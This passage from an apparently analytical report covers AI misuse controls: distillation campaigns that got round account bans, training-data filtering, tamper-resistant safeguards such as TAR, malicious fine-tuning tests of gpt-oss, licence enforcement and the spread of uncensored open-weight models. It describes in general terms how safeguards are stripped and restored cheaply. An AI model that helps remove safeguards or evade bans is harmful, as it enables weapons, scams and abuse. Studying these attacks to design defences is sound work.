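| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
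| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it has no comparable total. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. This isn't a reliable measure of growth, because the periods differ and some of the increase may come from better detection. The figures count the exchanges Anthropic observed rather than those it blocked. Many of the answers had already reached the companies, and Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen model.

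Alibaba's campaign shows that bans may do little to hinder a determined organization. Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba first used, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. An account that lasts only a few days can therefore still supply several thousand training examples. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the time that a safeguard adds to an attacker's project. That would be more informative here than the number of bans, and by that measure the first round of bans seems to have achieved little.

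Most of these details come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions. In February, for example, it reported that technical data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

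In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies probably relied in part on evidence from the American AI companies, so the advisory is not entirely independent confirmation.

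China had rejected similar claims before the September advisory. The Chinese embassy in Washington called an accusation in an April White House memo "pure slander," according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes an embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

Banning accounts one by one doesn't work well against such networks, so Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind suspicious traffic and act against all of its accounts together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. Other measures make the answers less useful for training, even if the user escapes detection. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full.

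Restrictions on the model itself may have had more effect than bans in at least one case. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

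## Restricting open-weight models before release

Fable's safeguards could hinder Zhipu because Anthropic ran the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, ban accounts or recall copies, so any technical limit has to be built into the weights before release.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

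Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can offer the model as a hosted service first. It could even let customers fine-tune the model while it monitors what they build. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this would typically not want to restrict the data customers train on, because the aim is to see realistic misuse while there is still time to react.

An attacker who retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards also has to succeed only once. On a hosted service, someone who needs 100 harmful answers may have to get past the safeguards 100 times. The attacker can also upload the retrained model, so nobody else has to repeat the work. A safeguard in published weights therefore has to hold against the most capable person who is willing to share, whereas a hosted safeguard can be useful if it slows most people down.

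Before release, a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train it so that its safeguards are hard to remove, or test how dangerous it is without them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the withheld knowledge is still in the weights. If the model never acquired that knowledge, an attacker has to add it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

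Their filter has two stages. A program first checks every document against a list of technical terms, which an AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier then screens the rest to select which to remove. Looking up words takes little computation and the classifier runs on only about 8% of the documents, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

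The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, including a good deal of harmless science. In the final stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 5.0%.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were much weaker than the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to correct the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

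They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after the main training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

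Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An attacker could therefore make up for the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less if the attacker already has a search tool, since they could use it without the model. But the model could still help someone who can find the right paper and needs it explained.

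Filtering also suits some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognizing it, which is a problem for the content-moderation company because its model must recognize abuse.

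Filtering the training data would also do little to protect the woman in the 20 photographs. The model mainly lacks her appearance, and the attacker already has pictures of her. If a developer left sexual images out of the original training data, the attacker could easily find some and add them through further training.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, even if it takes ten thousand fine-tuning steps. One fine-tuning run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, which costs about $50 to rent for that time.

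This estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable training data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand, and argued that data would be the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. If data is the real obstacle, the filter hinders people who would have to assemble it themselves but does little to stop a specialist who already has it.

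Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the data is available. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. Developers of some open biological models already filter their data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

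The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. In the largest model, most of the loss in predicting mutations came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

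Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, and between the two largest the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times the size of the largest would cost up to about $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not an organized group.

Other 2026 experiments have tried to make filtering stronger. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so that a general article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document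 filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that increased the model's error on medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

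| Method, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens of retraining needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reverse training | 2.09 million |

Undoing reverse training took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model. But the retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

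It is also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at this by learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions that require particular facts. Comparisons of safeguards by the number of tokens they withstand should account for what the attacker had to recover.

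Some of the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may come from the arrangement of the models' weights, and not only from the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a model's weights that leaves its answers unchanged but affects how fast it learns afterward. Applying this to the *Deep Ignorance* models changed which of them recovered faster in one type of attack. The finding applies only to those runs and that amount of retraining.

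Weak filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut to its biology data.

### Training a model to keep its safeguards

Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training. A developer with a finished model would prefer a safeguard that it can add at the end and attackers can't remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed the best-known such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

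TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which need not be hard to remove. The software then repeatedly simulates an attack. It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful knowledge has come back. It then adjusts the weights the model had before the attack so that the same attack would work less well next time. In symbols, the training looks for weights *θ* that minimize

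*λ*₁ × average of *L*₁(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*₂(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the model's weights after a simulated attack. *L*₁ is low when the attacked model still lacks the harmful knowledge, and *L*₂ is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two goals.

The definition of *L*₁ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's errors, this training disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training it to maximize the attacked model's uncertainty eventually worked over the whole attack.

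The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average scores on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would average 25%.

| Subject | Unprotected model | Earlier method (RMU), after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
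| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, RMU had almost no effect, while TAR kept scores fairly close to random guessing. TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Some types of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks also defeated TAR.

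Later tests of TAR were less favorable. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it, citing two outside studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including a version of Llama 3 8B that Tamirisa's team had protected with TAR. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with many settings. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since an attack that ruins the model isn't much use to the attacker. They rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

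TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model. But even before any attack, it had cut the general knowledge score from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model no longer followed the required answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced the average harm in one and had no effect on the other two. These results show that TAR can't keep a general-purpose chatbot from becoming an uncensored one. They don't contradict TAR's better scores for withholding knowledge, because the tests covered only refusals.

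The same thing has happened with other methods. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report defenses that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the most outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Developers should therefore discount claims of tamper resistance until independent testers have tried to break the defense.

### Retraining a model for harm before release

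If determined attackers can remove the safeguards, a developer should judge the model without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made malicious versions of gpt-oss-120b but did not release them.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to a web browser, and in hacking, using practice challenges from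 security competitions.

According to OpenAI, the tests addressed whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High. In biology, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two scored about the same on average. Retraining improved gpt-oss little at hacking, and it remained behind o3. None of the models could complete the simulated network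 break-ins without hints.

For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models from three Chinese developers. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best in biology, but mostly by small margins. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the malicious retraining. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

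The design was stricter than testing only the version that people would download. It was also somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models. The same retraining might have improved their results, making the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that better tools might have improved the model's performance, and that most of the tests measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although outside groups gave feedback.

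A deeper problem is that if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, a series of modest steps could make open-weight models dangerous without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves and recommend also considering absolute risk.

Few developers had published anything comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its evaluations of Llama models. In a paper first posted in 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release. Neither paper covers 2026 releases, and companies may have run tests they did not publish.

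### How much time a restriction buys

If such a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can decide not to publish the weights. Toner argues that this can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

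Toner argues that although training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of ability, so as that level gets cheaper to reach, controls would have to cover more people and machines, becoming more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land would be enough.

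She therefore supports limited delays, which lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer. Her examples of defenses include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Better forecasts would also help, because preparation could start before anyone builds a dangerous model.

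The lag between the best private models and their open equivalents seems short. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and in early 2026 Hossain and colleagues put it at "only several months." CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. A six-month lag gives security teams time to fix a lot of software, but it is too short for a vaccine program, which takes years.

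In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. If open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind, the best of them would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. OpenAI's justification for releasing gpt-oss, that even a maliciously fine-tuned version fell short of High, would then no longer have applied to them.

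Toner herself doesn't expect the strategy to be enough if AI advances very fast, and she warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. This possibility also limits what worst-case tests can show, because a developer can test a model only with the methods known at the time, while the weights remain available after new ones appear.

When a company withholds a model, the delay lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable one without the restriction. Withholding gpt-oss would have caused very little delay in biology, because comparable open models were already available. As with hosted fine-tuning, the case for restraint is strongest for a company that is well ahead of every open-weight developer. Filtering can extend the delay for attackers who lack the data to reverse it, even after the weights are public.

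Restricting new models can't delay harms that don't require a leading model, such as crude scams, because people have already published thousands of open-weight language models retrained to drop their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The person with the 20 photographs can likewise use a model that has been public for years. A developer that withholds its next image model, or filters the training data, may keep deepfakes from becoming more realistic or easier to make, but it can't take away the models people already have on their computers.

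## Licence terms and the spread of uncensored models

A developer that can't take back a model's weights can still attach legal conditions to them. A licence gives other people permission to copy, change and use the weights, and some developers grant it only for certain uses. Unlike a safeguard trained into the weights, a licence doesn't affect what the model does, so the model keeps working if someone breaks the terms. To enforce them, the developer has to find out about the breach, identify the person, and demand that they stop or take them to court.

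### What Thinking Machines forbids

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the Tinker training service, released its own open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same day, covers the weights and any modified version of them, and treats anyone who downloads or uses them as having agreed to its terms.

The policy bans a long list of uses, including helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, writing malicious code, running scams, sexualizing minors, promoting hatred, and making automated decisions that affect someone's rights in areas such as employment or housing. It also bans realistic depictions of the intimate parts of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Inkling produces only text, but a rule like that covers sexual images of the woman in the 20 photographs, a use that a scan of the photographs couldn't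 predict. The policy probably permits the content-moderation company's work, because it bans generating hateful or threatening content but not training a model to recognize it.

Users also may not "circumvent, disable, or remove" Inkling's safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. The policy's wording is convoluted enough that a lawyer could argue it bans removal for any purpose. The more natural reading is that it bans removal only for prohibited uses, so a researcher who removes the safeguards to study the model isn't in breach.

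Inkling's policy makes companies that build on the model responsible for their own compliance and for that of anyone they let use it. If a customer writes scam messages with a chatbot built on Inkling, the company running the chatbot has broken the policy too. This puts the duty on the company, which can see what users do, and gives it a reason to add its own filters, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends. The policy gives an address for reporting incidents but sets out no penalties, and enforcement depends on whether Thinking Machines is willing to pursue violators.

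### Two sets of terms for one model

The model card lists Inkling's license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets people use, change and share a work for any purpose. One user complained in a Hugging Face discussion that this label is inconsistent with the policy. If the policy covers every modified version, anyone who shares one has to pass the policy on, which they would have no reason to expect from the Apache label.

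The operator of an independent copy on the same site, also titled *Inkling*, already relies on the looser terms, offering the weights under Apache 2.0 alone and not treating the use policy as a condition of downloading or using them. The operator says this doesn't affect any agreement a person may have made directly with Thinking Machines. The copy had only 25 downloads in a month, so it matters more as an example than as a source of the model. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) offers a trial of Inkling under NVIDIA's own agreement and lists the policy only as a reference. A court might have to decide whether the policy binds people who get the model this way and never deal with Thinking Machines.

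Such confusion is common. Yuskeselieva, in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, cites research by Jewitt and others on models that are labelled as permissively licensed but lack the legal documents to support the label. Inkling's page had no separate licence file when the operator made the copy.

Meta's terms for its Llama models are more consistent, because the license refers to the use policy. ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of license texts, reproduces the Llama 4 policy, which bans impersonation, spam and fake reviews, among other things. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to include a notice and begin the model's name with "Llama." Later users can see from the notice that terms exist, and the name makes altered versions easier for Meta to find. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks edits to the older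 Llama 3 license, reported in August that Meta had moved the policy to a new web address without substantially changing its scope.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, refuses to call Llama open source because of these limits. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it insists that the term should mean unrestricted use.

Other developers restrict commercial use rather than harmful use. The license for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This clause is much easier to enforce than a ban on scams, because such companies advertise and Moonshot has money at stake, but it does not stop individual scammers from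 using the model.

### Enforcement so far

In May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to an open-source project that publishes models with their safeguards removed. The project deleted its Llama versions from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR, a technology news site. It then mirrored its software on a hosting service in Germany and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider.

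The notice worked quickly against a project that Meta could identify and contact. But it concerned only Meta's models, and the project could delete only its own copies. AI Productivity reports that the specific legal claims had not been fully disclosed, so Meta may have been enforcing something other than a limit on use, such as the naming rule. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers enforce bans on harmful use.

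Breaches are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 52 websites offering services based on uncensored models, mostly erotic role-play. The sites used 98 such models, 25 of which had licences restricting commercial use, and nearly half of the sites were breaching those licences. These businesses have names, web addresses and, in many cases, paying subscribers. A developer that doesn't pursue them is unlikely to pursue an anonymous person running a model at home.

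Some companies openly sell uncensored models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no." At the end of August, the startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai had published the original earlier that month.

### How many uncensored models there are

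An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The most detailed recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

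The final dataset contained 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. On average, each original had 2.4 copies.

Uncensored models are mostly made and copied by different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published just one uncensored model, and only 24% of producers also published copies. There were at least 1,011 copiers, but three accounts published 52% of the copies, and the largest of them published 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them.

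A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, more than three times the 3,471 originals. Most of the difference disappears in a like-for-like comparison.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | March 2022 to mid-2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What counts as uncensored | Any model without proper safeguards | A model whose safeguards someone deliberately removed |
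| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | 2,951 | 3,471 originals and 547 blends of several models |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

The totals are close partly by coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. Lin and colleagues included models that had never had safety training and so had no safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that many developers use as a starting point. Their finding that 25 uncensored models had more than a million downloads each is therefore weak evidence of demand for models with the safeguards removed.

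Lin and colleagues also searched differently, because many models have names and descriptions that don't show they are uncensored. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and trained software to recognize others, partly by their relationships to other models. For example, a model derived from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. They tested 84 of the models the software had identified and judged all of them uncensored. Across 11 kinds of harmful requests, uncensored models complied 69% of the time and ordinary ones 23%, so even an uncensored model may refuse fairly often.

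10a Labs relied on a single pass by one AI model and did no comparable check of how many models that pass wrongly included or missed. Its exact counts may be off, but copies probably do make up a large share, since Lin and colleagues found the same thing by another method.

A third count, which also includes compressed copies, is lower than both totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for terms that included "uncensored" and "roleplay," though "roleplay" may well have brought in models that nobody had altered. In the same study, the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, which were even more concentrated than the copying.

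All the figures in this paragraph are probably out of date. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterward. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. According to Akerman's *Intelligence Alert*, the maker of the tool the journalists used claims that people have created over 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

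### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their stated purpose was something like fraud, hacking or writing malware. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

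The study reports no category for clearly legitimate applications, so "ambiguous" covers everything from a private chatbot to a thinly disguised criminal tool. General-purpose chatbots are the largest group, at 37% of all applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools make up 16% each. Most of the projects also seem small. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or roughly seven each on average.

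Lin and colleagues got a very different result from a similar search. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged that 14, about 6%, were designed for malicious services. They described most of the others as benign. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers classed as "not safe for work." Not everyone would call erotic fiction malicious, but one of the 14 imitated Hitler and produced hateful text. The search also covered applications built on ordinary base models, which would lower the malicious share. Neither percentage measures how often people misuse uncensored models, because an application's published code doesn't show how many people run it or what they ask.

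Because developers can't see private use, direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls.

### What removal could achieve

If Hugging Face deleted an original uncensored model, an average of 2.4 compressed copies would stay online under other people's accounts. These copies are the easiest versions to run on a home computer. Popular models have many more copies. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by others, or more than nine each on average.

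Deleting all 3,471 originals would leave 8,164 copies, 70% of the combined total. At the rate of early 2026, producers would publish as many new originals within about ten months.

Acting against the three largest copiers looks much more efficient. They published 4,205 copies, more than all the originals put together. Removing those copies would cut the combined total by 36% and require Hugging Face to deal with only three accounts.

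There are several reasons to expect less than that. The originals would still be online, so others could compress them again, and about a thousand other accounts already do this kind of work. The three accounts dominate because their systems are efficient and partly automated, not because they can do something others can't. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms.

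Banning whole accounts would also remove many models that people use for ordinary purposes. The third-largest copier has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as compressed copies of uncensored ones. Hugging Face could instead remove the uncensored copies and tell the account to stop making them.

One of the three accounts, which had published 936 of the copies (11% of the total), disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models some time after 10a Labs collected its data. The company doesn't explain who removed them or why. It reports that copies of the models persist elsewhere, but not how many survive or whether people download them less than before. Those figures would be the best available test of whether action against copiers works.

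Some indirect evidence suggests that it could make a difference. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs notes that this growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models. The acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with a single command. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, readily available through Ollama, powers 30% of the applications.

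The timing fits the idea that convenience drives use but doesn't prove it, since interest in AI applications of all kinds was growing in 2025. If convenience does drive use, a service like Ollama could put off some casual users by no longer listing the most popular uncensored family, which would make those models harder to install. Every model would still be available somewhere, so a determined criminal would only have to look a little longer.

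Hugging Face has mostly relied on milder measures. Lin and colleagues write that the platform acts against uncensored models only when users report them. They found a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which warns visitors but doesn't prevent downloads, on 16.5% of the models they identified.

### Security testers and other legitimate users

Removal would also affect people who need a model that doesn't refuse. A security tester with permission to attack a client's network may find that an ordinary model won't help write the attack. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, said police may use altered models to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

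AI developers also need uncensored models. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Companies can make such versions themselves, but independent researchers may depend on published ones.

The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable for everyone, and that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. This is a reasonable objection to letting a few companies write the rules, but it doesn't show that every use they forbid is worth protecting, and almost nobody would defend a tool for making sexual content about children on those grounds.

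The break-even calculation used earlier gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose GitHub removed all 1,643 applications, and every application 10a Labs called ambiguous was legitimate. Removal would be worthwhile if the average malicious application did more than three times as much harm as the average legitimate one did good. With Lin and colleagues' count of 14 malicious applications and 215 others, the threshold rises to about 15 times. Both calculations assume that removal completely stops people from using the applications, which it wouldn't.

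Selective removal is a better option for GitHub than removing everything, because an application's purpose is easier to identify than a model's. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools, many of which could be used by either a professional tester or a criminal, but also nine applications dedicated to generating malware. Removing those nine would barely affect legitimate users. The uncensored models that such applications run on are harder to judge, because the same file can power both a malware generator and an authorized security test.

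A hosting site could require people to identify themselves and give a reason before downloading an uncensored model. Hugging Face already lets publishers restrict access to their models. A security tester could still get the model, and the site would have a record if something went wrong. But Sokhansanj notes that other people's reposted copies of a restricted model don't necessarily require a login. The rule would therefore have to cover compressed copies as well as the originals, and it would push some users toward sites without these checks.

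## Removing deepfake models from hosting sites

An image model made to depict one person usually has that person's name on it, so a hosting site can ban such models as a category without waiting to see how people use them. Civitai did this in May 2025, after trying since 2023 to restrict only certain uses. Uncensored language models are harder to judge in advance because they give little sign of what people will do with them.

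### Models of real people under the old rules

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, and added almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024 alone. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. Uploaders used the tag loosely, since at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

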